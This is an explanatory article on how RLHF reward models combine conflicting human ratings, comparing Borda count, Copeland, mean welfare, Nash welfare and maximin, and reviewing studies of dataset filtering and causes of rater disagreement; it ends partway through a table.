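# Maximin and other alternatives to averaging when human raters disagree

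## How do models learn from raters, and how can conflicting raters be combined?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further, partly on human judgments of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, usually paid workers, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict which response they will choose, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Raters often disagree, and standard training pools their judgments into one score. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, including maximin, which picks whatever is best for the worst-off group of raters.

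Human judgment matters most where nobody can check an answer against a fact. For example, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by two different models, and asks which is better. A program can often mark answers in mathematics or code, and developers now do much of their training that way, but they still use preference training for the rest. Language models make some of the comparisons in place of people, though the leading laboratories do not publish what proportion. Disagreement is still a problem when a model judges responses by written principles, because somebody has to choose the principles, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that this also requires combining people's preferences.

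### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations until it follows instructions. The result is called the reference policy. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution that gives every possible response to a prompt some chance of appearing. Developers then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses score higher. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI also used for ChatGPT, was trained with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

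A comparison contains no numbers, only a choice, so the reward model needs an assumption that links choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, which for each comparison is

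loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Minimising the average loss over all comparisons means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

Suppose raters compare the same two responses, A and B, many times and choose A 60 percent of the time. The loss is smallest when the formula also gives A a 60 percent chance, which happens when A's score is about 0.41 points higher than B's (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4). This gap measures how the choices divided, which may not match how much better any rater finds A.

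The final step looks for the policy that maximises

average score − β × (distance from the reference policy)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the policy drifts towards responses that score well without being good. A large weight β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

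If nothing limits what the policy can represent, the best solution makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), as Halpern and colleagues set out. If A and its rival from the pair above are the only candidates and start equally likely, the trained policy produces A 60 percent of the time with β at 1, which matches the raters' split, and 98 percent of the time with β at 0.1. So a weak penalty can make the policy almost always produce the response that a modest majority prefers, even when the reward model has captured the split correctly.

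Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts this relation, so it needs no separate reward model. It replaces a response's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. Developers put that quantity into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

### Where the raters drop out

Each training example for the reward model consists of a prompt, the response a rater chose and the response the rater rejected, with nothing to identify the rater. Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a single truth. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the population consists of several groups, the pooled model is fitted to the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. If 60 percent of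 the comparisons come from people who always choose A and 40 percent from people who never do, the model fits a 0.6 probability of choosing A. It would fit the same probability if every rater chose A six times in ten.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. This is too strong as a claim about the formula, since unanimous choices push two scores apart and an even split pulls them together. The scores cannot distinguish an even split from general indifference. In practice, though, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that their reward models separated contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones, even when trained on every rater's answer.

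Disagreement among raters is often removed before training starts. When several raters judge the same pair, the standard practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, is to keep only the majority label. A 60 to 40 split is then recorded the same way as a 100 to 0 split, whereas pooling the individual comparisons would at least preserve the proportions. Using majority labels also changes how the reward model ranks responses. It ranks them by how many head-to-head majority contests each one wins, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule.

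Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, among the largest recent public collections of human comparisons, are an example of heavy filtering of this kind. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three answers closest to one another and rounded their average. If those three were still more than two points apart, they dropped the task, which removed 10 percent. They also excluded the 22 percent of samples whose average rounded to zero. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 are excluded by this rule, so a slight preference held by two of three raters is treated as no preference. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the first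 filters and 0.878 after the last. The rise comes from deleting disagreement, so the final figure does not measure how far people agree.

A practical argument for the filtering is that it may make reward models more accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that no reward model of the same size trained on older, noisier datasets got more than 60 percent right on the hard conversational part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The model trained on HelpSteer2 got more than 80 percent. But the datasets differed in more than their filtering, and a benchmark with one right answer per pair cannot measure what the model has lost on questions without a single right answer.

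*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same procedure to the work of more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. It excluded the most contested tasks because a wide spread suggests either that the task is too subjective or that raters missed something important. Only the second is a mistake. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the ratings dataset on which both later ones build, acknowledged that differences between raters can also come from individual preference. It still left out about half of all annotations, including those of raters who consistently disagreed with the others.

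Picking a single winner can also exclude responses that most raters would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), a majority accepted at least two of the responses. However, participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80 percent of prompts. The study does show that a single winner leaves out widely acceptable responses, but other evidence is needed to show that distinct groups support them.

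### Four rules for combining raters

When raters want different things, fitting one score to all of them amounts to a collective decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, formally describes the possible rules for making them. Suppose raters fall into groups, each with a share of the population, and define a response's utility for a group as a number measuring how good the response is for that group.

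- Mean welfare, also called utilitarian welfare, is the average of the utilities, with each group weighted by its share.
- Nash welfare multiplies utilities instead of adding them. It raises each group's utility to the power of the group's share and takes the product, so a response that is worthless to any group scores zero.
- Maximin, the egalitarian rule, looks only at the group that a response serves worst, and picks the response for which that lowest utility is highest. The size of the group makes no difference.
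- Borda count is a response's average chance of being preferred to another candidate response by a randomly drawn rater. Under ideal conditions a pooled reward model ranks responses in this order.

Halpern and colleagues give a small example in which two responses have equal mean welfare but different Nash welfare. One response is worth 2 to every rater, and the other is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both have a mean of 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare (2 against about 1.7). Maximin also selects the first, because its lowest value is 2 rather than 1.

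Borda count needs only rankings, which comparisons supply. Mean welfare, Nash welfare and maximin need utilities, which comparisons do not reliably reveal. If 60 percent of raters choose A over B, they may care a great deal or hardly at all, and the other 40 percent may find B slightly better or find A intolerable. Wavering only partly reveals the strength of a preference, even though under the Bradley-Terry model people waver more between responses they value almost equally. Halpern and colleagues describe how two populations can produce identical choice frequencies and still differ in mean welfare, unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to recover the mixture of preferences. The data must then record which two answers came from the same person, and the standard triples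 omit this.

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. A prompt has four candidate responses, A, B, C and D. Sixty percent of raters value them at 10, 9, 7 and 5, and the other forty percent value them at 0, 2, 4 and 5, so the two groups rank the responses in opposite orders. Bold type marks the winner under each rule.

| Response | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Borda count | Mean welfare | Nash welfare | Lowest utility (maximin) |
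|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **0.60** | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 0.53 | **6.2** | 4.9 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 0.47 | 5.8 | **5.6** | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

The Borda column assumes that all raters always choose the response they value more. A then beats each rival with 60 percent of the choices, for an average of 0.60. B loses to A with 40 percent but beats C and D with 60, which averages 0.53. The utilities play no part beyond fixing the order: the minority could loathe A or merely like it least, and A would still win. (Raters who wavered according to the Bradley-Terry formula would produce somewhat different figures.)

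Mean welfare does take into account how strongly the minority feels. Moving from A to B lowers each majority member's welfare by 1 point and raises each minority member's by 2, which increases the mean even though more people lose than gain. Moving on to C would lower each majority member's welfare by 2 and raise each minority member's by 2, which would reduce the mean because the majority is larger. The rule therefore chooses B.

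Nash welfare weighs proportional changes. Moving from B to C reduces what the majority gets by less than a quarter and doubles what the minority gets, so Nash welfare ranks C above B. It ranks D below C, because moving to D would reduce what the majority gets by 29 percent and raise what the minority, a smaller group, gets by 25 percent. Maximin ranks D above C, because the minority is worse off than the majority under A, B and C, and D is the best option for the minority.

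### What the choice of rule depends on

Each of the four responses is right under some reasonable rule. The choice of rule depends on whether the disagreement is real, whether anyone can compare the two groups' utilities, and who should prevail.

If the forty percent had been clicking carelessly, there would be no second group to satisfy, and a rule that protected it would only protect label noise. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual answers behind two datasets that had previously released only merged labels, and found that raters conflicted on 39 percent of the pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. These counts do not distinguish mistakes from differences in what people want. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that labels on a subjective task are not all equally valid, because labelling data always contains some noise. But some conflicts are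 clearly not mistakes. Malaysians asked when their country became independent may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua and colleagues use this case to show how training on a single target can discard a historically sound answer.

Comparing the scores in the table also requires a 5 to mean the same for both groups. People use rating scales differently, so a generous rater's 5 may reflect less satisfaction than a severe rater's 4. Multiplying one group's scores by a constant can change the winner under mean welfare or maximin, but not under Borda count. Lambert notes that theorists escape some classic impossibility results about combining preferences by assuming that satisfaction can be compared between people. The assumption is therefore substantial, and it cannot be tested with comparison data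 alone.

Suppose, finally, that the disagreement is real and the numbers are exactly right. Replacing B with D takes 4 points from each of six raters in ten and gives 3 points to each of the other four. Mean welfare falls by 1.2, but the lowest welfare, which maximin tries to raise, goes up by 3. Collecting more comparisons would not settle which rule developers ought to follow, because both rules are already using accurate scores for every rater.

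## What does standard training compute when raters disagree?

Preference training averages how often each response wins, because the reward model is trained only on raters' choices. It doesn't average their utilities, as the common claim that it "averages the raters" might suggest. Averaging utilities would give mean welfare, which can rank the same responses in the opposite order.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

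Take one prompt with a fixed set of candidate responses. Suppose that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of candidates comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Let P(a, c) be the share of its comparisons with response c that response a wins. Let σ be the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the model predicts a share of σ(r(a) − r(c)). At the lowest point of the loss, the slope with respect to every score is zero. For the score of a, this condition works out as

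sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum of P(a, c)

where both sums run over all of a's rivals. Divided by the number of rivals, the right-hand side is a's Borda count. The fitted model therefore gets each response's average chance of winning exactly right, though it can be wrong about individual pairs.

One more step gives the ranking. Add one half to both sides, as if a had also met itself and drawn. The left-hand side is now the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all candidates, with t set to r(a). This is the same function of t for every response, and it always rises with t. So one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. (If a response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score grows and never reaches a lowest point. A small penalty on large scores solves this, and the ranking result still holds.)

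In the earlier example, 60 percent of raters ranked the four responses A, B, C, D, and 40 percent ranked them in reverse. The fitted scores are about 0.31, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.31. With these scores, A would beat B in 55 percent of comparisons, C in 60 percent and D in 65 percent. The true figure is 60 percent for all three, so the errors cancel.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952. These early derivations assumed that the formula itself had generated the comparison outcomes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the ranking result for reward models trained with hidden context, which means anything that affects a comparison but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

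They also checked it in a simulation whose alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equaled its value. At 0.8 and above, its utility was either twice its value or zero, decided by a hidden coin toss. Mean utility therefore rose steadily over the whole range, but the Borda count dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The fitted scores followed the Borda count.

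### When the mean and the vote conflict

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though poorer students need that information to work out how to pay for college.

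The paper gives no utilities for this example, so suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20 percent. The mean gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, so mentioning the grant raises mean welfare. But the response that mentions it loses 80 percent of comparisons, so its fitted score is 1.39 points lower than the other response's. If both responses are equally likely before training, the trained policy mentions the grant 20 percent of the time when the penalty weight β is 1, and about once in a million times when β is 0.1.

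These figures assume that users always choose the response they value more. If they wavered as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the response with the grant would still lose, winning 42 percent of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which 70 percent of raters gain 1 unit from a response and the other 30 percent lose M units. Even if raters waver, that response wins just over half of its comparisons however large M is, so the pooled fit still ranks it first.

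It would be natural to conclude that standard training follows the majority, but it does not reliably do that either. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, called X, Y and Z here:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean welfare | **6.0** | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.25 |

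X has the highest mean, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to each of the others. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to every rival. Standard training still ranks Y first, because 90 percent of raters prefer Y to Z, while only 60 percent prefer X to Z. Without Z among the candidates, X would come first, so the order of X and Y depends on a response that is worse on average than either of them.

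### When pooled comparisons can reveal the mean

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda ranking and the mean ranking agree. It concerns how far each response's value to a given rater deviates from its average value across raters. These deviations must have the same distribution for every response, be independent across responses, and vary enough that any difference in means affects some choices. The value distributions of any two responses then differ only in their means, so raters choose the response with the higher mean over any third response at least as often as they choose the other, and they prefer it to the other more than half the time.

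The condition fits a rater whose judgment fluctuates by a similar amount on every response. It could also fit stable tastes, if liking one response did not predict liking another. It does not fit groups with shared values, which tend to disagree sharply over some responses and hardly at all over others. In the student-aid example, the deviations are −2.2 and +8.8 for the response with the grant and all zero for the response without it.

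In general, no method can recover the mean ranking from comparisons alone, and an example with two responses proves it. Suppose that response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response b is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for a mean of 1. In another population, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for a mean of −1. Comparisons split evenly in both populations, so any method that always gives the same answer to the same data must return the same ranking for both and be wrong about one of them. More comparisons or a larger reward model would not help.

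Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to the utilities themselves, rather than to comparisons, converges on the mean utility, whatever the hidden context. Developers could do this with numerical ratings, but only if a given rating meant the same thing from every rater, an assumption they can avoid by using comparisons.

### Why strong preferences count for little

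Writing the Borda count another way explains most of these results. A response's Borda count is the average, across raters, of the percentage of candidates it beats in each rater's ranking. Standard training therefore converts each rater's utilities into ranks and averages the ranks. When a rater's utilities have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this conversion enlarges differences in the middle and shrinks those at the extremes.

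Aouad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that each rater scores responses by a weighted sum of features, and that the feature differences in the comparisons follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then recovers a weighted average of the raters' feature weights, in which less confident raters count for more. The discount on confident raters grows only in proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their total contribution levels off above zero as those preferences get stronger. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it says that the fit ignores the most confident raters in the limit.

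Whether this is a fault depends on who holds the strong preferences. It is a fault in the student-aid example, where the minority has far more at stake. But a rule that followed mean welfare would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Under Borda count, a small group cannot get its way just by caring, or claiming to care, a great deal about a harmless remark, although raters can still gain by misreporting the order of their preferences.

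Halpern and colleagues also credit Borda count with favouring broadly accepted responses over polarising ones. Y in the table above is such a compromise, since it is worth something to everyone, while X is worth nothing to 40 percent of raters. The classic objection is that such a rule rewards blandness, because many raters may find a response tolerable without anyone wanting it.

### What majority labels change

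Training on majority labels ranks responses by Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. The share of raters who prefer one response to another becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count becomes the proportion of its rivals that it beats by majority vote.

Copeland's rule ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, so majority labels would move X to the top of the table. In the student-aid example, these labels would turn the 80 percent preference for other content into 100 percent, and only a penalty on large scores would stop the gap between the scores from growing indefinitely.

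This description fits large panels of raters better than small ones. If 60 percent of a population prefers a response and three randomly chosen raters judge each pair, the majority label favours that response 65 percent of the time rather than every time. Training on these labels therefore exaggerates majorities but doesn't produce a true Copeland ranking.

Both rules need only the share of comparisons that each response wins against each rival, which is all that pooled data contain. Many other voting rules need more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each place in a rater's ranking, Borda count is essentially the only one that pooled shares determine. Suppose one rater ranks three responses b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pair splits one to one, as it would if the rankings were a, b, c and c, b, a, but the first choices are different.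 Pooled comparisons therefore cannot show which response most raters would put first.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If training can set each response's score independently, the fitted scores never contradict a unanimous preference. When every rater prefers a to b, a does at least as well as b against every other candidate and also beats b, so a has the higher Borda count. Real reward models can't set each score independently because they compute all scores from the same parameters, which lets them score responses that nobody has compared.

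Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that when a reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, training can make it rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. They studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of numbers, called features, and score it by a weighted sum of them. Some real reward models resemble this, because developers train only a final layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the response.

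Their counterexample has six responses, each with two features (the numbers here are illustrative). Two thirds of raters value the sum of the features, and the rest want the first feature to be as low as possible and ignore the second. Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the two groups rank them in opposite orders. The other three are near-copies of these, at (1.99, 1), (0.99, 1) and (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value (−0.01, 0.02) at 0.01 and (0, 0) at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. But the best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.46 and the second only about 0.02, so the copy scores about −0.004, below the original's 0.

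Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Within that limit, training lowers the loss most by fitting frequent comparisons and pairs whose features differ widely. A pair of nearly identical responses barely affects the loss, even when all raters agree about it.

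Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs with a broad family of loss functions, and with every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. They do construct a rule that respects unanimity. Among the responses that a linear model can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, the rule puts the one with the highest Copeland score first. It then fills the remaining places in the same way. This is a theoretical result, and they do not claim that the rule trains better models.

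The more flexible reward models that researchers have analysed have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it also occurs with polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on their parameters, with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, and for the networks this number grows roughly as the cube of the width. They also show that better data can help. Under suitable assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

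These theorems show that reward models can violate unanimity, but not that they often do. The constructions depend on carefully placed near-copies, whereas developers commonly train the features along with the final layer. Large groups of raters are also seldom unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when a few written principles replace the raters. A response could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

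### Near-duplicate responses

Because Borda count averages over the candidates, the scores depend on which candidates are in the set. Suppose we add two rewordings of Y to the set of X, Y and Z, and raters like them exactly as much as the original. X still wins 60 percent of its comparisons with every rival. Half of Y's comparisons are now with its own copies, and it wins 50 percent of those, so its Borda count falls from 0.65 to 0.575. X moves into first place, although nobody's preferences have changed.

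Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, so near-duplicate responses are likely. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) say that when someone adds a near-duplicate, a robust method should give it almost the same score as the response it resembles and barely change the other scores. They prove that the standard method of fitting scores does not meet these conditions.

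Their repair weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so responses in a crowded region get small weights. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In the example, the three versions of Y would split roughly the weight that Y had alone, and Y would return to first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if raters' choices change gradually as responses change.

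The repair depends on a good measure of distance between responses. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close in wording and opposite in meaning, and a measure that treated them as duplicates would reduce the weight of a real disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers must now decide when two responses count as close, instead of having to find the duplicates.

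### An attempt to recover the mean

No method can recover the mean ranking for every population, but one might succeed for most realistic populations. Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which changes only the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on how far apart two responses' scores are, while the sign estimator's loss depends only on whether the scores order the responses as the rater did. Minimizing this loss means finding the scores that agree with as many individual comparisons as possible.

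The method assumes that raters' utilities are distributed symmetrically around the mean, so for every rater who values a response 3 units more than average, another values it 3 units less. Economists often make the same assumption when they model consumer choice. Under this assumption, the response with the higher mean also wins more than half of its comparisons with the other, so following the majority on each pair gives the mean ranking. The standard fit can still be biased even under this assumption. The student-aid example is not symmetric, because a small group gains a lot and a large group loses a little. The sign estimator would follow the majority there and rank the response with the grant lower, as standard training does.

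The method recovers the order of the mean utilities but not their scale. The missing scale matters little for training, since developers adjust the penalty weight β anyway. The new loss is harder to minimise because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps whenever two scores swap order. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve and make the curve steeper as training proceeds. For linear utilities, they prove that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

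They tested the method on 200 simulated raters. Each was GPT-4o-mini, a language model, given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model estimated how likely that person was to prefer one response to another on 43,834 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. The researchers fitted a linear utility function to each simulated rater, treated the average of these functions as the truth, and generated new comparisons from the individual functions. They measured error as the angle between the estimated weights and the true average, where 0 degrees is perfect and 90 degrees means the two are unrelated.

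With 200,000 comparisons, the error was about 63 degrees for the standard fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The share of pairs the model ranked differently from the true mean fell from about 13 percent to just under 8 percent. The simulated raters did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. The sign estimator also did better than Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, which sorts raters into groups and fits a reward model to each. That algorithm improved on the standard fit with two groups, but its results worsened with three or five.

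The test covered fairly mild disagreement. On a typical pair of responses, two simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring the first. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers widened these differences, but they did so by scaling up each person's distance from the average, which does not create a small group with far more at stake than everyone else.

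## Are disagreeing raters mistaken, or do they want different things?

The available evidence suggests that raters disagree mostly because they want different things, and less often because they make mistakes. However, this evidence comes from researchers who read contested pairs and judged what might have divided the raters. Vote counts cannot confirm those judgments, because carelessness, indifference and a firm minority can all produce the same split. Developers still need to tell these causes apart, since standard methods for cleaning up label noise also remove the views of consistent minorities.

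### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined the causes of disagreement directly in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair, and they could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers took the difference between a rater's two scores as the preference and counted a difference of 1 as slight. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. On 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

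The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, in four classes, from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160 percent.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
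| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
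| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or garbled text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. A rater could prefer either without being wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences of this kind influence more than 75 percent of disagreements. Even the last row of the table covers errors in the responses, not careless raters. Some raters miss these errors, and others notice them but consider them unimportant.

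However, the classification has no category for careless rating. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the raters. If someone had clicked at random on the necklace pair, the researchers would still have attributed the disagreement to length. They also classified only contested pairs, so the study cannot show whether responses differ in length just as often in pairs the raters agreed on. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately about the causes (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study is good evidence that contested pairs usually give raters reasonable grounds to disagree, but weaker evidence that those grounds explain the votes.

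The type of task also helps show whether raters are mistaken or want different things. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* distinguishes tasks by how much they depend on the person doing them. When two people count the words in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they may be drawing on different experiences and beliefs, and no set of instructions could make one answer correct. Choosing between a long and a short reply to the necklace question is much more like judging the remark than counting words.

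### How reward models and model judges handle contested pairs

A reward model that took account of disagreement would give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard reward models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct language model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, using a single merged score for each response. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed, 1.22 on contested pairs, 1.34 on sharply contested pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. Disagreement narrowed the gap, but much less than a tie did.

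The researchers also tested whether the size of the gap could identify sharply contested pairs. They measured how often a model ranked a contested pair as more contested than one that raters agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5, and the standard models did slightly worse, scoring between 0.40 and 0.49.

Reward models that predict a spread of opinion did better. One predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score, which together give the probability that a rater will choose each label. A difference of less than half a point between two responses counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits these probabilities to the proportion of raters who chose each label. This model scored 0.62 at detecting contested pairs in MultiPref and 0.58 in HelpSteer2, and it predicted raters' choices as accurately as the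 standard models. Another model predicts how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s. It scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2, so it would still put about one in three such comparisons in the wrong order. These models predict that raters will disagree, but not why, since many careless ratings would also give a response a high variance.

Language models that act as judges also usually pick a winner on contested pairs. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner on 74 percent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 it did so somewhat less often, on 57 percent of contested pairs and 65 percent of agreed ones.

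The judge also tended to favour compliance when raters were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused. It chose the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Zhang and colleagues then examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model judge. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured complying every time. A developer who had chosen a cautious policy would lose points on this benchmark for responses that many raters support.

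### How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

Raters agree with each other only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite older raw agreement rates of 73 percent for general instructions and 76 percent for summaries. Two raters would agree 73 percent of the time if every pair of responses split raters 84 to 16, but real datasets mix nearly unanimous pairs with evenly split ones.

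Low agreement does not show that raters are unreliable, because perfectly consistent raters can disagree if they want different things. High agreement does not prove that the labels are good either, because strict instructions can produce it. *Maximizing Signal* retells the story of researchers who classified television programmes by type of violence and focused so much on consistent labels that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime series.

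A more informative figure is how often a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It can't be calculated from MultiPref or HelpSteer2, because different raters judged each pair and none judged it twice. Public voting sites offer little more. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

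Automatic estimates of label noise cannot distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that look wrong based on a trained model's predictions. It flagged 1.4 percent of labels in one dataset, 3.6 percent in HelpSteer, 39 percent in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48 percent in a dataset drawn from Reddit. The paper reports these figures as noise rates, but Cleanlab has only the text and the label to work from, so it can flag a firm minority view just as it would a slip.

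### Why a vote count cannot settle the question

Suppose that 70 percent of raters choose response A over response B. At least three very different populations could have produced this result:

| Population | Votes for A | Same answer when asked again | Would choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but slips 30 percent of the time | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| 70 percent always choose A and 30 percent always choose B | 70% | 100% | 0% |
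| 40 percent always choose A and 60 percent have no preference and pick at random | 70% | 70% | 60% |

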